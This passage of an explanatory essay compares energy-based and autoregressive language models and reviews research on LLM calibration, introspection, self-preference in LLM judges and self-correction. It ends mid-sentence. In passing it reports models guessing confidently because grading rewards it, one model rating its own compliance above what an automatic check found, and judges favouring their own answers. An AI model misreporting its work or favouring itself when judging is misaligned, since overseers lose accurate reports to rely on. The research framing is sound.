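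Converting an autoregressive model into an EBM takes time proportional to the length of the answer, but converting an EBM into an autoregressive model takes exponential time, because the soft values depend on all possible continuations. Training on examples avoids the explicit conversion, since both kinds of model have the same lowest achievable loss. When Blondel and colleagues trained tiny versions of both, with vocabularies and texts small enough to compute Z exactly, the two reached the same loss at nearly the same speed.

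They also bound the error from imperfect learning. If every token score is within ε of the ideal one, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' distributions over answers of T tokens is at most 2Tε. (This divergence is a standard measure of difference, and is zero when the distributions are identical.) For ε = 0.01 and an answer of 1,000 tokens, the bound is 20, which is so loose that the two models could disagree almost completely.

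Blondel and colleagues attribute failures like the one on the star-shaped map to the difficulty of finding the best possible parameters, not to the goal of next-token prediction. That is consistent with their theorem. In the lay summary of *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, they write that a model that learns to predict the next word perfectly acts as if it had planned its whole response. No actual model predicts perfectly, so these failures can still occur in practice.

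The mapping also doesn't depend on whether an answer is true. A high score means that an answer is likely, if the model learned from text, or well rewarded, if it learned from ratings. An EBM assigns an energy to every answer, but a wrong answer can have a low energy. If the people who rated solutions to the pencil problem had all approved 310, an EBM trained on their ratings would give 310 a low energy, and gradient descent would lead to it efficiently.

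### What each kind of model gives up

An older theoretical result is less favourable to LLMs. *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (Lin, Jaech and colleagues, 2021) shows that a standard autoregressive model, which does only a polynomial amount of computation for each token, cannot match a distribution in which computing the next token's probability takes more than that. More data and training do not help unless the number of parameters grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

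Sudoku on ever larger grids illustrates the problem. If each text in a collection gives a puzzle followed by its solution, a program can easily check a finished text by looking for duplicates. But to predict the first digit of the solution, a language model has to solve the puzzle, and most theorists believe that no method can do this quickly as the grids grow. An EBM can easily represent the collection by giving low energy to correct solutions.

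The drawback is that the EBM still has to find the grid with the lowest energy to produce a solution. Lin and colleagues describe a tradeoff. Autoregressive models can quickly generate a text and compute its probability, but they cannot represent some distributions. EBMs can represent those distributions but give up generating text efficiently. Autoregressive models with latent variables, which write some hidden text before the visible text, instead give up computing the visible text's probability efficiently.

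Reasoning models resemble this third kind if one treats the chain of thought as the hidden text. The exact probability that such a model answers 320 is a sum over every chain of thought that could lead to that answer. Nobody can compute this sum, but having the model solve the problem fifty times and counting how often it answers 320 gives an estimate. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) interprets the result of Lin and colleagues to mean that, in practice, an autoregressive model may have to be much slower or much larger to match a model that scores whole texts. The paper also says that EBMs can be difficult to train.

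So EBMs have an advantage in principle at scoring answers, but generating answers is as hard as before. Whether EBMs are worth using depends on how well people can train them and use them to search for answers.

### Kona and Sudoku

The main public evidence for Kona is a comparison in Logical Intelligence's *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026). The company set up a website where Kona and several LLMs, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, attempted the same hard Sudoku puzzles. After about a week, Kona had solved 96.2% of them, in an average of 313 milliseconds. The LLMs had solved 2% overall, and the best of them, GPT-5.2, had solved 6.9%. The company put the cost at about $4 for Kona and $11,000 for the LLMs. The company ran the test itself, and no outside group appears to have published a test of Kona.

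Logical Intelligence switched off code execution for all the models because, according to a note on the demonstration page, the LLMs would otherwise run a brute-force search in Python, which the company regards as cheating. That rule is fair for a test of unaided reasoning, but it excludes the sensible way to solve a Sudoku with an LLM. A short program that fills in digits, checks for conflicts and backs up when it gets stuck will solve any valid 9 × 9 puzzle, usually in well under a second. An LLM that can write and run such a program should therefore do better than Kona.

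The models also differed in their training. The company says that it did not fine-tune the LLMs on Sudoku and that Kona learned the rules without seeing solved puzzles. In a separate experiment, the company trained Kona on solutions with half the digits hidden. In both cases Kona was trained on Sudoku, while the LLMs were general-purpose systems. TWiT's *Why Energy-Based AI Models Could Change How Businesses Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of an interview with the company's chief strategy officer, also describes EBMs as trained on data for the specific task. Logical Intelligence maintains that its test compares architectures, not exposure to Sudoku, but the test cannot separate the effects of the two.

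The company calls the LLMs' failure "an inherent structural limitation" that more computation cannot fix. The theorems on chain of thought contradict this, because a transformer that writes enough intermediate tokens can carry out the same search as the short program. In practice, though, *Sudoku-Bench* (2025), which has no connection to Kona, found that 100 Sudoku variants were very hard for the leading LLMs of the time. Part of the difficulty is understanding unfamiliar rules, which a model trained only on ordinary Sudoku could not read.

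Logical Intelligence (2026) reports that another of its products, an agent called Aleph, has solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of competition mathematics. But Aleph coordinates Kona, LLMs and other tools, and a proof checker verifies its solutions, so the score doesn't isolate Kona's contribution.

Logical Intelligence describes a more modest role for Kona than the Sudoku comparison suggests. In *Yann LeCun joins Logical Intelligence as founding chair of research board*, Padmanabhan (2026) quotes the company as saying that Kona is "not a chatbot, assistant or generator" and that its purpose is to decide which actions other software may take. When the company announced Kona, Bodnia said that general intelligence would need EBMs, LLMs and world models working together. LeCun's own company focuses on world models.

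### Energy-based transformers

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to language in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*. Their network takes in the text so far and a guess about the next token, which is a set of probabilities that starts out random. It outputs an energy for the pair, and gradient descent then adjusts the guess to lower that energy. Training compares the final guess with the token that actually came next, so the network learns to give lower energy to guesses closer to the right token.

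This model still writes one token at a time, and its energy scores only the next token, not a whole answer. The model can use more computation on a difficult token by taking more steps, or by starting from several random guesses and keeping the one with the lowest energy. On text unlike the training data, these methods improved perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by as much as 29%. An ordinary transformer makes one pass per token and cannot improve in this way. The gain from choosing among guesses grew from 4–8% to 10–14% as training went on, which suggests that the energy became a better measure of which guesses are good.

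Having an energy function evidently isn't enough to make a network a good judge, because how it is trained also matters a great deal. On one dataset, taking more steps and choosing among several guesses improved perplexity by 18.7% when the researchers varied the step size during training, but by only 0.2% when they didn't.

Gladstone and colleagues also report that their models improved up to 35% faster than ordinary transformers as data, layers or computation increased, though the advantage was slight for computation and number of parameters. In one comparison, the energy-based model did slightly worse than the transformer on its training text (33.4 against 31.4, where lower is better) but better on three of four other datasets, including school mathematics problems (43.3 against 49.6).

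These models were too small to solve many of the problems, so the researchers measured perplexity instead of correct answers. The models were also too small to benefit from a chain of thought, so the ordinary transformer could not use LLMs' usual way of spending more computation on a hard question. The researchers expect both kinds of model to gain equally from chains of thought. They extrapolate to about a thousand times more data than they used when they claim that energy-based transformers would outperform ordinary ones at the scale of modern LLMs.

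### Small models that revise whole answers

Two small networks, the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), have attracted attention for beating LLMs at puzzles. HRM comes from the Singapore company Sapient, and *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced TRM as a simpler alternative. Both repeatedly revise a complete answer instead of writing it from left to right, but they are not EBMs because they don't compute an energy.

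TRM stores the question, its current answer and a block of numbers that it uses as scratch paper. One tiny network updates the scratch paper six times, then uses it to update the answer. TRM repeats this cycle over as many as 16 rounds. In training, it compares its answer with the correct one after every round, so the network learns to improve whatever answer it has so far. It also learns to estimate whether that answer is correct. Jolicoeur-Martineau saves training time by using this estimate to decide when to move on to another puzzle. In testing, TRM runs all 16 rounds regardless and doesn't use the estimate to select its answer.

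Both networks trained on only 1,000 puzzles from the Sudoku-Extreme collection, along with reshuffled copies of them. HRM solved 55.0% of the test puzzles and TRM solved 87.4%. DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 and o3-mini solved none, but they had not trained on those puzzles. A network of HRM's size that did train on them, but had to answer in one pass, also solved none, so the success seems to depend on revision as well as training.

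The results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, are less striking. TRM scored 44.6% on the first version and 7.8% on the second, outscoring several LLMs, but Grok 4 scored 66.7% and 16.0% in the same comparison. All these scores are from 2025.

*The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, an independent analysis by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, raises doubts about the explanation for HRM's success. HRM scored 32% on hidden tasks from the benchmark's first version and 2% on the second. Its developers had reported 41% on public tasks from the first version. Replacing HRM's two-level design with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about five percentage points. Repeated revision mattered much more. Allowing one revision added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the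 score.

Most of that benefit came from revising during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained without revision when both answered in a single round. Letting HRM determine when to stop, instead of fixing the number of rounds, changed its score by only a few points. ARC Prize also found that HRM can work only on puzzles whose identifying codes it has seen in training. When trained only on the examples from the 400 evaluation tasks, it still scored 31%. HRM is thus closer to a method for learning particular puzzles than to a general reasoner that judges its own work.

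In *Energy-Based Reasoners*, Chen, Gladstone and colleagues later added an actual energy to such networks, replacing the learned revision step with gradient descent on a learned energy function. They use the same function to score the current state, improve it, decide when to stop and choose the best of several attempts, without any outside checker. They report 99.9% accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme and near-perfect accuracy on puzzles with many correct solutions, for which TRM can give only one answer. But *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) raised HRM's score on Sudoku-Extreme to 96.9% without an energy, so doing well there does not require one.

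*Classical Energies Learn to Reason 1,000x Faster than Looped Models* (Whittington, 2026) revisits an energy function that John Hopfield and David Tank proposed in the 1980s and lets a program learn the function's weights. The resulting model, CRAM, took 42 milliseconds to train on one graphics processor.

| Model | Uses an energy | Sudoku-Extreme puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| One-pass network, 27 million parameters | No | 0.0% |
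| HRM, 27 million | No | 55.0% |
| TRM, 5 million | No | 87.4% |
| HRM with later improvements | No | 96.9% |
| Energy-Based Reasoner, 1.8 million | Yes | 99.9% |
| CRAM | Yes | 99.996% |

Whittington concludes that energies are a promising way to learn reasoning from data, but that researchers should stop using such easy puzzles to test whether these methods scale. This warning also applies to Kona's comparison. Sudoku has a short list of exact constraints that an energy function can represent almost directly, but no such list exists for a legal argument or a medical diagnosis. None of these experiments tested whether a learned energy can tell good arguments or diagnoses from bad ones.

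## Do language models know when they are wrong?

Like an energy function, a language model can score a candidate answer if a user asks how sure it is. The model that answered 310 to the pencil problem might say it is 80% confident. This number helps with revision only if it tends to be lower for wrong answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right. If a model answers 100 questions, claims 80% confidence in every answer, and gets 60 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. If it claimed 60% every time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the 40 wrong answers, because it would be the same for all 100.

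Now suppose the model gives 90% to the 60 right answers and 65% to the 40 wrong ones. Its average confidence is still 80%, so it is as overconfident as before, but a user can remove every error by discarding answers below 80%. Discrimination is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

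The Brier score reflects both abilities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model that always claims 80% scores 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.8² = 0.28, worse than the 0.25 it would get by always claiming 50%. The model that claims 90% or 65% scores 0.175.

### Early evidence

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that the largest models gave to the options were close to how often those options were correct. Replacing one option with "none of the above" made this calibration noticeably worse.

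For open questions, a model wrote an answer, then read it and gave the probability that it was true. These probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones on trivia, arithmetic and programming, and larger models did better. The probabilities were well calibrated only when the prompt contained worked examples. Models also tended to rate their own answers as plausible, which made the task harder. Showing the model several other answers it had written to the same question helped. In the pencil problem, for example, seeing 320 four times and 310 once would be evidence against 310.

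Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of question, but the predictions were poorly calibrated. A model could make such predictions by learning which questions are hard for everyone, without learning anything about itself. To test this, the researchers compared two models of similar ability trained on different data. Each was only somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's.

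### Why models guess

Later training can damage calibration. In OpenAI's measurements, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) reprint these measurements in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and argue that both stages of training encourage confident errors, for different reasons.

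Their argument about pretraining starts from the fact that any language model can double as a classifier, which accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a high enough probability. If that classifier often confuses true statements with false ones, the model must also generate false ones. Roughly,

rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of misclassification

with small corrections that Kalai and colleagues spell out. Birthdays are a good example because no pattern predicts them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear there only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

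The proof covers any model that learns the distribution of its training text, whether or not it is a transformer or predicts the next token. An energy-based model trained to do so would therefore face the same bound. A system could avoid the errors by answering only questions it can look up and outputting "I don't know" for the rest, but its outputs would then no longer match the distribution of the training text.

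Later training could teach a model to admit doubt, but most tests favour guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right still earns 0.1 points on average. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

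"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model a confidence threshold t, then giving one point for a correct answer, zero for declining, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points from answering, so it should decline, while one that is 95% sure expects 0.5 and should answer. The arithmetic shows that ordinary grading rewards guessing, because it doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, but finding out how much of models' overconfidence comes from that reward requires training experiments.

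### Recent measurements

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions, each with four options, and had them state their confidence. Some questions had answers that no model could work out, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103. A model that guessed at random and always claimed 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the worst, at 0.367. One human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

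Several of the five models whose calibration scores were worse than random guessing were reasonably accurate, which suggests that an accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. The researchers stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but this is weaker evidence because its calibration score equals the best one to three decimal places. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found the reverse in Claude Opus 4.5, which was fairly well calibrated on proof tasks although it got only 41% of them right.

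High confidence scores matter most to users. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited models that answer questions by using tools. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly every answer a confidence score of about 98%, but was right about 82% of the time. Because its scores barely varied, they gave users little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave more varied scores, which roughly matched its accuracy on the easier version of the test.

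The gap between confidence and accuracy can be much larger when a model predicts its success on a hard task. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After removing problems that were already solved or badly stated, they had 87 left. The model predicted that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine.

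| Stated chance of success | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The model's stated chances are far too high, but they rank the problems usefully. The AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 24% of the problems it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 7% of the rest. These figures are imprecise because there were only nine successes. The design also somewhat exaggerates the overconfidence, because a model that picks its most promising problems will tend to pick ones whose chances it has overestimated. Khaitan and colleagues found that the model often mistook a plausible first step for most of a proof, as mathematicians also do.

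More reasoning doesn't reliably help models judge whether they are right. On ConfidenceBench, GPT-5's Brier score (lower is better) was 0.141 at its low reasoning setting and about 0.12 at the two higher ones. But *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) examined questions that models got wrong at every setting, and found that longer reasoning made them more confident in their wrong answers. The average calibration error rose by seven percentage points for o3-mini and two for Claude. Both results can hold because extra reasoning may correct some answers while making the model more confident in the errors that remain.

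### What stated confidence measures

A model's stated confidence may not be an estimate of correctness at all. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence. He later showed them their answer and let them either give it to an imaginary user or withdraw it and admit they didn't know. If the rating measured only the chance of being right, it should predict this decision about as well as it predicts correctness.

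In four models without long chains of thought, the confidence ratings predicted the decision considerably better than they predicted correctness. Their AUROC for correctness was 0.51 to 0.68, barely better than chance at the low end. The probability the network assigned to the answer's token predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and showed no consistent bias towards predicting the decision. Kumaran found the same bias in the stated confidence of four reasoning models. So asking a model how sure it is can reveal less about whether it is right than its token probabilities do, but companies often don't release those probabilities.

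### Information that a model has and doesn't use

Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations instead of the text it produces. For each token, the model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model's answer is right.

In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split chains of thought from six open reasoning models wherever a word such as "wait" or "alternatively" introduced a new attempt. Another model marked the answer in each attempt as right or wrong, and a probe learned to predict the mark from the reasoning model's hidden state at the end of the attempt. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on competition mathematics and 0.67 on logic puzzles. The best probe, for a 32-billion-parameter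 model, exceeded 0.9 on a harder set of competition problems. A probe for a non-reasoning model from the same family as the 8-billion-parameter model did much worse, which suggests that training on long chains of thought strengthens the signal.

The probes were also well calibrated on the kind of problem they were trained on, with an average error of at most ten percentage points in 21 of 24 combinations of model and dataset. They worked less well on other kinds of problems. A probe trained on school mathematics scored only 0.56 on logic puzzles, so it had probably learned signs of correctness specific to mathematics.

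If a probe can predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is correct, those states contain information about correctness. This doesn't show that the model uses the information. Researchers train the probe using the correct answers, and the model may have no comparable way to extract the information itself.

Zhang and colleagues tested how well the 8-billion-parameter model used this information by stopping it as soon as the probe rated an answer at least 90% likely to be right. Accuracy stayed at 88.6%, and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 85%, it wrote 24% fewer tokens and accuracy fell to 88.2%. Without this intervention, the model kept checking answers that its hidden states already indicated were probably right. This result is evidence against Bodnia's claim that an LLM cannot inspect its reasoning midway, at least if she means that nothing in the network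 tracks whether the reasoning is going well. But it supports a weaker criticism, that the model makes poor use of this information.

To show that a model uses some internal information, researchers have to change its hidden states and see whether its behaviour changes. When Kumaran pushed Gemma 4's hidden states in a direction associated with stated confidence, the model changed how often it withdrew its answers. Before the model was told that it could withdraw an answer, its hidden states already predicted whether it would, and they reflected that decision more than whether the answer was right. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that training can improve stated confidence mainly by sharpening how the last layers translate an existing signal.

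### Can models report on their own internal states?

People know that they are hungry without watching themselves eat. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) explains that a language model's report of its own state is no evidence of such access if another model can guess that state equally well from the first model's text.

Binder and colleagues (2024) tested for privileged access by fine-tuning a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They then trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour to make the same predictions. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the first model was more accurate, which suggests that it had information that its behaviour alone did not reveal.

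*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises two objections to earlier evidence of introspection. The models needed fine-tuning before they showed strong signs of it, and a model might predict itself better than a second model can merely because the second model learned from different data or learns in a different way. The researchers avoided fine-tuning and asked models to judge sentences, for example whether they were grammatical. A model's judgements matched its own word probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

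*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) reviews another experiment, which addresses the objection that a model can guess its own preferences from common sense. Researchers fine-tuned two models to make choices according to randomly chosen weights, then asked the models for those weights in a separate conversation. After further training on accurate self-reports, the reported and actual weights had a correlation of about 0.75 on new topics. Untrained models could not guess the weights. But the fine-tuning might have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model could recite without observing any of its decisions.

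*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) asked models whether they had produced a text at a high or low temperature. They did no better than chance, and no better than other models that read the same text. The test may be unfair, because temperature is applied to the scores after the network has computed them, so the hidden states at that point contain no record of it. Still, the result shows why a plausible self-report proves little on its own.

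Anthropic's study *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models notice direct changes to their internal state. The researchers told a model that they might inject a thought. They then added a pattern of activity corresponding to a concept, such as text in capital letters, to its hidden states, and asked whether it noticed anything. In control trials they added nothing. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injected thought and named it correctly, and some other models did so less often. Claude Opus 4.1 reported the thought immediately, so it could not have inferred the concept from its own earlier remarks.

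The controls are essential because asking the question can lead the model to claim an unusual experience. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a version of the test in which the prompt says that half the trials are controls. A model that always claims to notice something is then right half the time, but it can rarely name the concept by luck. The Anthropic researchers also warn that some details, such as an injected thought seeming "overly intense", may be embellishments. Their result is good evidence that a hidden state can sometimes cause an accurate report about it. It is only indirect evidence about self-evaluation, because the slip in 27 × 4 may not leave a comparable pattern for the model to detect.

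### Finding errors in one's own text

Tyen and colleagues (2024) tested finding errors and fixing them separately. Models were poor at locating the first mistake in a chain of reasoning, but they could often correct it when told where it was.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asks whether it also matters whose error it is. He took a question with a wrong answer, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and presented it in two ways. In one, the wrong answer was part of the user's message. In the other, he placed it at the start of the model's own response and let the model continue. The error was identical, so a model that corrected it only in the user's message must have had the knowledge to correct it in its own. He measured the difference as

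blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in how often it reaches the right answer when the error is its own rather than a user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training, on tasks ranging from trivial sums to competition mathematics.

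Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 57% to 90%, nearly matching the 91% of its reasoning counterpart, R1. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. Tsui attributes the difference to training data. Words like "wait" and "however" appear dozens of times in a typical chain of thought used to train reasoning models, but rarely in the answers that ordinary models learn to imitate.

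These results show that models fail to correct many errors because they don't start checking, not because they are unable to judge. But the errors differed in position as well as authorship. An error in the user's message comes before the model starts its response, while an error in the model's own response comes partway through it, and Tsui acknowledges that his design cannot separate the two effects. Every test item also contained an error, so the tests don't show whether reading "Wait" would also lead models to abandon correct answers.

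The errors were also planted. When Tsui instead took mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as a user's text, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. He treats this as a lower bound on how often models miss errors they could have caught. The models may have lacked the knowledge to correct the rest.

*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (Tang, 2026) reports a related failure in programming. Models described a requirement correctly in their plans, violated it in their code, and then rated their compliance higher than an automatic check did.

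### Do models favour their own answers?

Developers often use one language model to grade the outputs of several models, including its own. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) credits Panickssery and colleagues with early evidence that models can recognise their own text and tend to prefer it. A judge that often picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, though, because a strong model's answers may be better.

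Researchers have tried several ways to separate bias from quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes studies that use tasks with checkable answers, where a vote for a wrong answer is clearly a mistake. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead compares a judge's scores with reference scores from three other models. This method also works for essays, which have no answer key, but the three models may be biased too.

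A language model judging answers may choose its own wrong answer more because the question is hard than because it favours itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge chooses its own wrong answer with how often it chooses a wrong answer from a different model of similar ability. If the rates were 40% and 35% (invented figures), only the five-point difference would count as self-preference, and the rest would be ordinary bad judgement.

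Adjusting for quality can make this bias disappear. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 rated its own selections far above those of others, but nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. Once the researchers accounted for quality and excluded two judges that gave inflated ratings to almost everything, they found no preference for a judge's own work. However, the ten judges varied considerably, and *Who Judges Matters* cites other work in which judges still favoured models from their own family after quality was taken into account.

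Favouritism may be a smaller problem for self-correction than repeating the same mistake. If a model calculates 27 × 4 as 98 both when it answers and when it checks, it will approve that answer whoever wrote it. Comparing how the model judges its own wrong answers and another model's removes this kind of error from the measured bias, because the model makes it in both cases, but the model still approves the wrong answer.

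## Does asking a model to look again improve its answer?

If a model's mistakes are only occasional slips, it might catch them on a second look. In 2023, several research groups reported large gains from having models review and revise their answers. Later that year, researchers at Google DeepMind repeated some of these experiments and found other explanations for the gains.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

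In Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, a single model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it, and rewrites the answer using that feedback. The model can repeat the last two steps several times. One test asked for a passage that used all 20 to 30 given concepts. Huang and colleagues report that the original score for coverage of those concepts rose from 44 to 67.

In Reflexion, which Shinn and colleagues published the same year, a model that fails a task writes a note about what went wrong and reads it before trying again. The method needs something other than the model to detect the failure. In programming this can be a test suite, but in Reflexion's question-answering experiments it was the answer key. A third method, RCI, also used an answer key. The reported gains were about 7 points on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, and 15 points on CommonSenseQA,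 a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

### Taking away the answer key

Huang and colleagues ran these procedures both with the answer key, which they used to stop revision as soon as the answer was right, and without it, so that the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy after up to two rounds of revision.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without it |
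|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

An answer key that shows which answers are wrong can by itself produce much of the gain on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA offers five options, so a random guess after one wrong answer has a one in four chance of being right. If that guess is also wrong, the next has a one in three chance. Two random guesses would correct half of all errors and raise GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key.

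*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' second attempts at four-option mathematics questions with blind guessing. The models were told whether each first answer was right. Guessing among the three remaining options would correct 33.3% of the errors. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%, but Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B corrected only about 17%, presumably because they kept their wrong answer or switched to another tempting one. Being told when they were right helped the weaker models mainly by stopping them from changing right answers.

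Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it changed a right answer to a wrong one more often than the reverse. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, but these figures are imprecise because Huang and colleagues tested it on only 200 of the problems, where the fall is a net loss of 13 answers. But GPT-4-Turbo also lost accuracy, and Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

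### Votes and better first prompts

Reviewing an answer takes extra computation, so a fair test compares it with other ways of using the same amount. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for multi-agent debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and revise their own. Three copies of GPT-3.5 debated each GSM8K problem for two rounds, which took nine responses in all, and reached 83.0%. A majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. A vote among three reached 82.5%, so the two rounds of debate added only half a percentage point. One possible reason is that the copies no longer make independent mistakes once they have read each other's answers.

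In the writing task, Self-Refine's original first prompt didn't clearly require the passage to include every concept, but the feedback step asked the model to look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 scored 81.8 in one call, compared with the 67 that Self-Refine had originally reached with seven calls. Applying Self-Refine to these better drafts lowered the score to 75.1.

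Huang and colleagues limit their conclusion to reasoning. They accept that models can judge some properties of a text, such as whether it is inappropriate, and that revision can improve its style or safety.

### Did the review prompt cause the damage?

Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, blame the wording of the prompts. Huang and colleagues first prompted the model to find problems with its answer, then to improve the answer based on those problems. In an example from Liu and colleagues, GPT-3.5 correctly chose "field" when asked where to find a snake in tall grass. When prompted to find problems with that answer, it wrote that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When asked only whether the response was the most appropriate one, it kept "field".

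The experiment covered four models at temperature zero, a setting that leaves almost no randomness in their answers. With the "find problems" wording, GPT-4-Turbo's average accuracy across several tests fell from 89.1% to 80.5%. With a neutral prompt, it rose from 89.1% to 89.7%, and the other three models gained about one point each.

Huang and colleagues had already tried a more balanced prompt at temperature zero, which said that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round. Liu and colleagues reply that the words "correct" and "incorrect" are enough to sway a model, and their own results with such a prompt were also mostly negative. This reasonably explains the disagreement, but it also means that the benefit depends on the prompt's exact wording.

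The benefit is also small. Asking the model to look again takes three calls and gains one point, whereas a vote among three responses raised GPT-3.5's score on GSM8K by nearly six points in Huang and colleagues' experiment. Liu and colleagues found larger gains in the Qwen 2.5 family, where the 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 73.7% to 85.4%. But its first answers were less accurate than those of the 3-billion-parameter model, so something other than a lack of ability may have lowered their accuracy.

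The second pass may also help simply by adding reasoning. GPT-3.5 scored 75.4% on CommonSenseQA when it answered without explaining itself, and 75.9% after it reasoned about its answers and then judged them. It also scored 75.9% when it reasoned before answering and didn't review its answers. Liu and colleagues accept this comparison and describe self-correction as similar to chain-of-thought prompting. Huang and colleagues had asked why a model that can correct an answer didn't get it right to begin with. The added reasoning explains this, but it also suggests that a model that already reasons at length has less to gain from a second pass.

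In their 2024 survey, Kamoi and colleagues found no earlier work in which a model successfully corrected its answers on general tasks by prompting itself for feedback. They found that self-correction worked when reliable feedback came from outside the model, when developers had trained the model extensively to correct itself, and on a few tasks unusually well suited to it.

### Counting repairs and damage

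The effect of revision on accuracy depends on how often it repairs wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. The recovery rate r is the share of wrong first answers that it repairs, and the harm rate h is the share of right ones that it spoils. If a is the initial accuracy, then, as Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows,

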